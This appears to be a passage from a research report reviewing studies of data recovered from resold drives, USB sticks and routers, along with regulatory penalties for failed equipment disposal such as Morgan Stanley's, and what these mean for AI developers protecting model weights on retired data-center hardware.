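The ICO, the British regulator, got a more encouraging result. In December 2010 it asked the security company NCC Group to obtain about 200 drives, according to WiredGov's *ICO report finds many people becoming a ‘soft touch’ for online fraudsters*. Computer Weekly's *Infosec 2012* (2012) reported that 38% were properly wiped, 14% were unreadable and 37% had no personal data, which leaves about one in ten that did.

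### Flash drives, phones and routers

A student at Abertay University examined 100 used USB drives and SSDs, according to TechRadar's *Here's why you should never sell used USB drives or SSDs*. Although 98 looked empty, only 32 had been properly wiped. Using publicly available tools, the student recovered every file from 42 devices and some files from another 26. Studies at the University of Hertfordshire similarly found recoverable data on two-thirds of used USB drives and memory cards, Information Security Buzz reported. None of these figures is specific to data-center SSDs.

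The evidence on phones is limited. NCC Group examined only ten phones and 20 memory sticks, and found a negligible amount of personal data on them. The security company Rapid7 (2019) bought 85 devices, only six of them phones, from 31 businesses in Wisconsin and found that almost none of the devices had been wiped.

Network equipment is more relevant to a data center. *How I (could've) stolen your corporate secrets for $100* (Camp, 2023) describes 18 used corporate routers that the security company ESET bought for a test laboratory. One didn't work, and two were a matching pair from the same network, so Camp counted 16 networks. Nine of the routers still held their complete settings, five were wiped, and two were protected well enough to reveal only network addresses. Camp didn't open the cases or use any forensic tools.

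All nine router configurations identified the previous owner and contained VPN credentials, scrambled administrator passwords or both. Eight included keys that routers use to recognize each other. Four included credentials for connecting to other networks as a trusted party. Some of the owners had paid to have their routers shredded.

One router came from a data center company, which blamed a contractor. Camp couldn't establish whether this was true. Three of the organizations that ESET tried to warn had not replied after many months, so a developer should make it easy for outsiders to report such a find.

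### The main studies compared

The table gives percentages of readable devices where the published counts allow it. The Kessler and Blancco figures are percentages of all the drives bought. The ICO figure is based on the assumption that the drives without personal data held other files.

| Study | Year and place | Sample | Bought from | Held data | Recovery method | Run or paid for by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
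| Garfinkel and Shelat | 2003, US | 158 drives, 129 working | eBay and other sellers | 53% | Copying each drive and searching the copy | MIT researchers |
| Jones and colleagues | 2008, five countries | 338 disks, 219 readable | Auctions, computer fairs, eBay | 72% | Tools for restoring deleted files | BT and Sims Lifecycle Services (**sells disposal**) |
| Kessler International | 2009, US and Canada | 100 drives | eBay | 40% | Examination by a forensics company | Kessler |
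| ICO | 2010–12, UK | About 200 drives | Mainly online auctions | About 56% | Examination by NCC Group | ICO |
| Martin and colleagues | 2016, UAE | 40 disks, 33 readable | Computer and phone shops | 79% | File-recovery software | University researchers |
| Blancco and Ontrack | 2018, four countries | 159 drives | eBay | 42% (sensitive data) | Analysis with a data-recovery company | Blancco (**sells erasure**) |
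| Abertay University | 2021, UK | 100 USB drives and SSDs | Online sellers | 68% | Publicly available tools | University researchers |
| Camp | 2023 | 18 routers, 16 counted | Resale market | 56% | The routers' normal commands | ESET (sells security software) |

### Why the percentages don't form a trend

The rates range from 40% to 79%. Much of that variation comes from what the researchers counted, so the rates can't be used to judge whether sellers are getting better at erasing data. In the MIT study, the failure rate among working drives is 91% if you count every drive that wasn't properly sanitized, 53% if you count only those with recoverable files, and 38% if you count only those with significant personal information. "Recoverable" can mean a file that anyone can open, a deleted file that software can restore, or a fragment of a file that newer data has partly overwritten.

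Unreadable drives also distort the comparison, because Jones and colleagues excluded them when calculating the 72% figure from the 2008 survey. As a share of all 338 disks, the figure is 47%, much closer to Kessler's finding of data on 40 of 100 drives, which McNevin (2009) reported in *Second Hand Drives Spill Many Secrets*.

Leaving out dead drives may also hide some of the worst cases. Jones and colleagues thought many of their unreadable disks probably still held everything stored on them when they failed. A later owner may be able to read such a drive. Benchmark.pl's *Oddał dysk do Amazonu* (2026) describes a customer who returned a damaged drive to Amazon and heard nearly two years later from a stranger in Germany who had the drive and the customer's family photos.

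A single careful or careless seller can change the result of a small study. Eight of the 11 completely blank drives in Garfinkel's larger collection came from one eBay seller. Even if the 33 readable disks from the UAE were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 89%.

Old data has also been found on flash chips in USB drives sold as new. The earlier study found it on 75 of 614 drives. A larger follow-up, *Poor Sanitization Practices and Questionable Digital Evidence* (Schneider, Fukami and colleagues, 2025), found it on 76 of 1,211 cheap drives and on none of 435 expensive ones. If the 1,211 include the original 614, the other 597 added only one case, and the rate fell from 12% to 6% without any change in anyone's behavior.

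The studies also miss equipment that never reaches the market. Suppose a company retires 1,000 drives, shreds 900, sells 50 that it has wiped properly and sells 50 with data still on them. A researcher who buys all 100 drives on sale will find data on half of them, although the company sold only 5% of its retired drives with data on them.

Companies that sell data erasure or equipment disposal have paid for several of the studies, and they benefit from alarming results. Blancco excluded drives wiped with its own software from its 2018 study, according to Paben (2019). That removed some successful erasures from the sample and probably raised the failure rate. The study found personally identifiable information on 15% of drives. *Two-thirds of used disc drives on Craigslist and eBay contain sensitive data* (ITPro) reports that Blancco's 2016 study found it on 67%. Sellers are unlikely to have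 improved that much in two years. But independent researchers also found high rates, so commercial interest can't fully explain the results.

### What carries over to AI data centers

A well-run AI data center should do much better than these sellers because it can encrypt its drives from first use, and many cloud providers destroy drives instead of selling them. Most of the equipment in the studies lacked such protection. Only one of 100 used hard drives bought by the company Secure Data Recovery was encrypted, according to TechRadar's *Millions of deleted files recovered in hard drives purchased online*.

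But the operator of a large site has many chances to make a mistake. If a site has 125,000 SSDs and the operator correctly encrypts, wipes or destroys 99.9% of them, 125 still leave with readable data, and any one of those might hold a complete model. None of the equipment bought in these studies exposed anything that cost as much to produce as a model does.

Professional staff also overlook parts. Crawford (2021) repeats a second-hand story about a server that someone "sanitized" and sold with several drives still inside, because they had missed the extra drive bays that the manufacturer put at the back. A technician who removes the eight cache drives from a DGX B300 server could similarly forget its two boot drives. Routers and switches are even easier to overlook, because people may not think of them as storage.

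*Security and Privacy with Second-Hand Storage Devices* (Salehzadeh Niksirat, Korka and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of Swiss buyers of used devices. Many didn't look at the contents, often because they formatted the device immediately, and none used forensic techniques. An ordinary buyer with a drive full of model weights might therefore erase it without knowing what it held.

Someone looking for a particular company's equipment is much more dangerous, and the search can be cheap. Matthew Bryant, a security engineer at Snap, collected 50 million listings from eBay and the Chinese resale site Xianyu and used software to read labels in the photos. IT Brew's *The corporate secrets being sold alongside 50 million used IT assets* (2024) reports that Google's text-recognition service would have charged $1,500 per million images, or about $375,000 for his roughly 250 million. He used old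 iPhones instead, some of which cost $40.

One buyer bought an Apple backup device at an office clearance sale and found internal login details, bank account information and passport scans on it. He also bought a hard drive from Foxconn, which makes Apple's products. Someone had drilled a hole in the drive but missed the disk inside, which still held internal testing software and factory login details. Apple is known for guarding its secrets, so an AI developer shouldn't assume that a strong security culture is enough to keep sensitive data off discarded equipment.

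China's Ministry of State Security warned in October 2026 that foreign intelligence agencies may use resale sites and scrap dealers to obtain old equipment from important industries. In the warning, which Xinhua republished as *废旧设备里，藏着“活数据”* (2026), the ministry advised owners to be suspicious of buyers who offer well above the market price. It gave no figures, so the scale of the threat is unclear.

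A developer could use Bryant's method defensively by searching resale sites for its own asset labels and serial numbers. A match would reveal a failure that might not appear in the disposal company's certificates. The search would miss sellers who remove the labels or leave them out of the photos.

### No study of used AI servers

Researchers do not appear to have published any study in which they bought used accelerators or AI servers and searched them for data. The closest work on accelerators, *LeftoverLocals*, looked at what one program can read from another in a running GPU, which is a different problem.

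Cost may be one reason. ESET's routers typically sold for $50 to $150 each. If a used accelerator sold for $5,000, which is a guess, 50 eight-accelerator servers would cost $2 million. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that new generations of chips arrive every 12 to 18 months and reduce what buyers will pay for old ones, so the price could fall quickly. That would make the servers more affordable for researchers and for anyone else hoping to find data on them.

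A developer can do its own study by having a laboratory test a random sample of its retired drives. If 1% of the supposedly wiped drives still held data, a test of 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Because the developer has a list of every drive, it can also include drives that no longer work and avoid most of the sampling problems that affect studies of equipment already on sale.

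## What penalties have followed failed disposal?

Organizations have paid from a few hundred thousand dollars to about $170 million after strangers obtained old equipment with personal data on it. Morgan Stanley, a US bank, paid the largest total after it closed two data centers in 2016 and lost track of most of their drives.

### How Morgan Stanley lost its drives

Morgan Stanley's wealth management business hired a moving company to clear its data centers in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022) gives the fullest account. The movers handled about 4,900 devices, including about 1,000 hard drives in 53 storage arrays, though many of the devices held no data. They also took about 8,000 backup tapes.

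The moving company, which E-Scrap News identified from court records as Triple Crown, had no experience in destroying data, and Morgan Stanley knew that the company's business was moving and storage. Under the contract, a specialist firm would wipe and resell the devices, and Morgan Stanley would get 60–70% of the proceeds. Customers who later sued alleged that the bank had canceled an earlier disposal contract with IBM to save about $100,000.

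Early in the project, Triple Crown stopped using the specialist and began selling unwiped drives to another company, AnythingIT, without telling Morgan Stanley. AnythingIT could have wiped the drives, but it believed they had already been wiped. It resold them, and some ended up on an internet auction site. Triple Crown continued to charge Morgan Stanley for wiping.

Morgan Stanley missed several warning signs:

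- It had access to the specialist's tracking database, which Triple Crown's project no longer used after the switch. Nobody at the bank monitored it.
- Triple Crown emailed it "certificates of indemnification" and called them certificates of destruction. They carried AnythingIT's letterhead and stated only that AnythingIT had taken possession of the devices and the risk of loss. Nobody at the bank reviewed them.
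- It apparently never asked for its share of the resale money.
- It learned of problems with Triple Crown's records in March 2017. Two months later, it lowered its rating of the company's risk from "Moderate" to "Low".

In October 2017, an IT consultant in Oklahoma told Morgan Stanley that he had bought some of the drives online and could read the bank's data on them. The bank bought them back but did not notify roughly 15 million customers until July 2020. In June 2021 it recovered another 14 drives, 13 of which contained at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. Most of the drives were still missing when the SEC issued its order in September 2022.

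Morgan Stanley's only evidence that the 8,000 tapes were destroyed is an email AnythingIT sent about 18 months afterward. In it, AnythingIT said that the tapes had gone to an incinerator, but that the bank's lot number didn't match AnythingIT's own.

Morgan Stanley's arrays each split their files across several drives, so a buyer needed most of an array's drives, in the right order, to read the data. The bank's policy therefore advised staff to use secure transport or avoid sending several drives from one array together. The movers left the drives in their shelves, and AnythingIT sold them that way. Similarly, if a developer sold an AI server with all its cache drives in place, the buyer would get every piece of a model that had been split across them.

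### Encryption and serial numbers

Morgan Stanley had a separate problem with branch-office devices that stored fragments of recently used documents. The devices could encrypt data, but the bank didn't turn encryption on until 2018. Because of a flaw in the manufacturer's software, the devices then encrypted only new or overwritten data, leaving older fragments readable.

The bank retired about 500 of these devices in 2019. Checks in 2020 and 2021 found that 42 devices were missing, including some retired before 2019. All 42 may have held unencrypted customer data. Encrypting the devices from first use would probably have protected that data.

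Careful record-keeping can raise a false alarm, as it did in another Morgan Stanley project. In 2017, Triple Crown certified the destruction of 61 servers with 244 drives, but the serial numbers didn't match the bank's list. Each drive had more than one serial number, and the two companies had recorded different ones. The drives no longer existed, so Morgan Stanley had to use manufacturers' information to confirm the numbers. A developer and its disposal company should agree in advance which number to record.

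### What Morgan Stanley paid

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, acted first, with a *Consent Order* (2020) that covers both the data centers and the branch devices. The customers' lawsuit ended in a settlement, and the *Memorandum of Law in Support of Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Final Approval* (2022) gives its terms. Six states also investigated, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Security Lapses Affected Personal Information Belonging to More than 755,000 NJ Residents* (2023).

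| | Date | Amount | Legal basis | Main failure found or alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | October 2020 | $60 million | Federal information security guidelines for banks | Choosing and monitoring vendors badly, with no proper inventory of customer data |
| Customers | August 2022 | $60 million fund, plus at least $8.2 million in costs | Private claims, settled | Failing to dispose of equipment properly |
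| SEC | September 2022 | $35 million | Safeguards Rule and Disposal Rule | Inadequate written policies and too little protection during disposal |
| Six states | November 2023 | $6.5 million | State security, privacy and consumer laws | Not checking vendors' work or reading their documents |

These amounts total about $169.7 million, roughly 1,700 times the alleged saving from dropping IBM. Morgan Stanley neither admitted nor denied the findings of the OCC and the SEC.

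The customers' fund came to about $3.90 for each of the 15.4 million people notified. It paid for two years of fraud monitoring and up to $10,000 per person for losses traceable to the incidents. It also covered the lawyers' fees, which the judge cut from the requested $20 million to $13.6 million (Perera, 2022, *Class Attys Get Reduced Fees In $60M Morgan Stanley Deal*). Morgan Stanley, which had argued that there was no evidence of misuse, also agreed to pay the investigation firm Kroll to look for the missing devices.

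The states counted 3.37 million people whose information was compromised, far fewer than the 15 million in the SEC's order. They may have used a stricter definition, since Morgan Stanley notified everyone potentially affected.

### Health-sector cases

The ICO fined Brighton and Sussex University Hospitals NHS Trust in Britain £325,000 after some hard drives meant for destruction were sold online with records of patients' HIV treatment and staff members' criminal convictions. In 2010, the trust's IT provider hired an individual to destroy about 1,000 drives at the hospital. That person removed at least 252 of them during five days on site, according to the ICO's *NHS Trust fined £325,000 following data breach affecting thousands of patients* (2012).

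The provider's staff usually supervised the work, and the worker apparently didn't know the code to the storage room. The trust could not explain how a quarter of the drives had left the building. It initially assured the ICO that only four drives were affected, but a university then reported that one of its students had bought more (20 in all, according to Out-Law News' *NHS Trust to appeal against £325k patient data breach fine*).

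The ICO fined the trust £325,000 despite its argument that it had hired an experienced provider and recovered every drive sold on eBay. The trust dropped its plan to appeal and paid £260,000 after an early-payment discount, according to *Brighton and Hove hospital trust ends fight over £325k fine* (le Duc, 2012).

NHS Surrey, another public health body, replaced an approved disposal company with one that worked for free in return for the right to resell parts. A member of the public later bought one of NHS Surrey's computers online and found patient records on it. The ICO (2013) fined NHS Surrey £200,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Fines NHS Surrey £200,000* reports that the new company had given written assurances and destruction certificates, but NHS Surrey had no written contract with it and didn't watch the destruction.

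The US insurer Affinity Health Plan returned leased photocopiers without erasing their hard drives. CBS News bought one and found medical details on it, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *HHS Settles with Affinity Health Plan over Photocopier Security Breach* (2013). Affinity paid $1,215,780 to settle potential violations of health privacy rules affecting up to 344,579 people. The health department, HHS, found that Affinity had left the copiers' drives out of its risk analysis. AI developers could make the same mistake with leased servers.

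In a more recent case, a buyer of equipment from a bankrupt Dutch healthcare company found a hard drive with clients' and employees' data. The Dutch regulator fined the bankruptcy trustee €310,000, according to Taylor Wessing's *Hefty fine for Dutch bankruptcy trustee for breaching privacy rules* (2025). On appeal, the court ruled that the trustee had duties under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If an AI company goes bankrupt, the person selling its servers may therefore be responsible for the users' data on them.

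| | Rule | Outside party's role | Failure the regulator stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighton, 2012 | UK Data Protection Act | IT provider's worker took drives meant for destruction | Weak security for highly sensitive data |
| NHS Surrey, 2013 | UK Data Protection Act | Disposal company sold computers with data on them | No proper contract, and no checks on destruction |
| Affinity, 2013 | HIPAA Privacy and Security Rules | Leasing company received unerased copiers | No risk analysis or procedures for the copiers' drives |
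| Dutch trustee, reported 2025 | GDPR | Buyer found the data and alerted the regulator | Personal data left in equipment for sale |

### Why hiring a vendor is not a defense

Morgan Stanley and the two NHS bodies paid penalties even though contractors had sold the equipment. Health Net also had to fund a settlement after IBM lost Health Net's drives. Contractors and their staff can also face punishment, as Wisetek driver Nikhil Parekh did, but this doesn't release the organization that hired them from liability.

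The regulators cited customers for their own omissions, such as not vetting a subcontractor or not reading a certificate, and didn't automatically blame them for a contractor's misconduct. An organization that took these precautions and still suffered a theft might get a smaller penalty or none. These cases can't show how often that happens, because regulators have less reason to publicize cases in which they find no violation.

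### Laws that protect model weights

All the penalties described above concern personal data. The SEC's rules cover customer records and consumer reports, HIPAA covers health information, and the GDPR covers information about identifiable people. A developer that sold a drive holding only model weights might not break any of these laws, however valuable the weights were.

European law is less clear, because models can memorize parts of their training data. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous. Weights could therefore count as personal data if someone could extract people's details from them.

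Trade-secret law lets a developer sue but doesn't require it to protect its weights. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information qualifies as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't have it. Careless disposal could weaken the developer's case that it took reasonable measures. The developer may also find it hard to sue someone who innocently bought a drive at auction, at least until it tells the buyer what is on the drive.

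California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish and follow a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must describe, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security and doesn't mention disposal, so a framework could leave out retired drives. But a developer that promised in its framework to destroy those drives and didn't could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

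SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that lost a drive containing weights would usually not have to report the loss to the state under this provision.

The EU's rules come closer to covering disposal. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show they comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Under the code, developers should keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt stored copies and restrict physical access to data centers. These protections apply until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

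A retired drive that still held weights would therefore remain covered, and the register should show that it was missing. The code doesn't specify how to erase or destroy a drive, though, or who should witness the work. It exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Under the code, theft of weights may also count as a serious incident, which a developer should report to the EU's AI Office within days.

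A developer can fill in the missing details by contract. The states' settlement is a useful template, although it binds only Morgan Stanley and concerns personal data. It requires disposal companies to document their work, send the bank records of it and impose the same security requirements on subcontractors. A developer could extend these terms to model weights and add a ban on changing subcontractors without its approval. Triple Crown would have broken such a ban when it switched to AnythingIT.

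But the developer would have to enforce such a contract itself, and vendors may cap what they pay, as Equinix does for remote hands. Damages also can't retrieve a copy of the weights, so a developer should probably bargain harder for the right to inspect the work than for larger damages.
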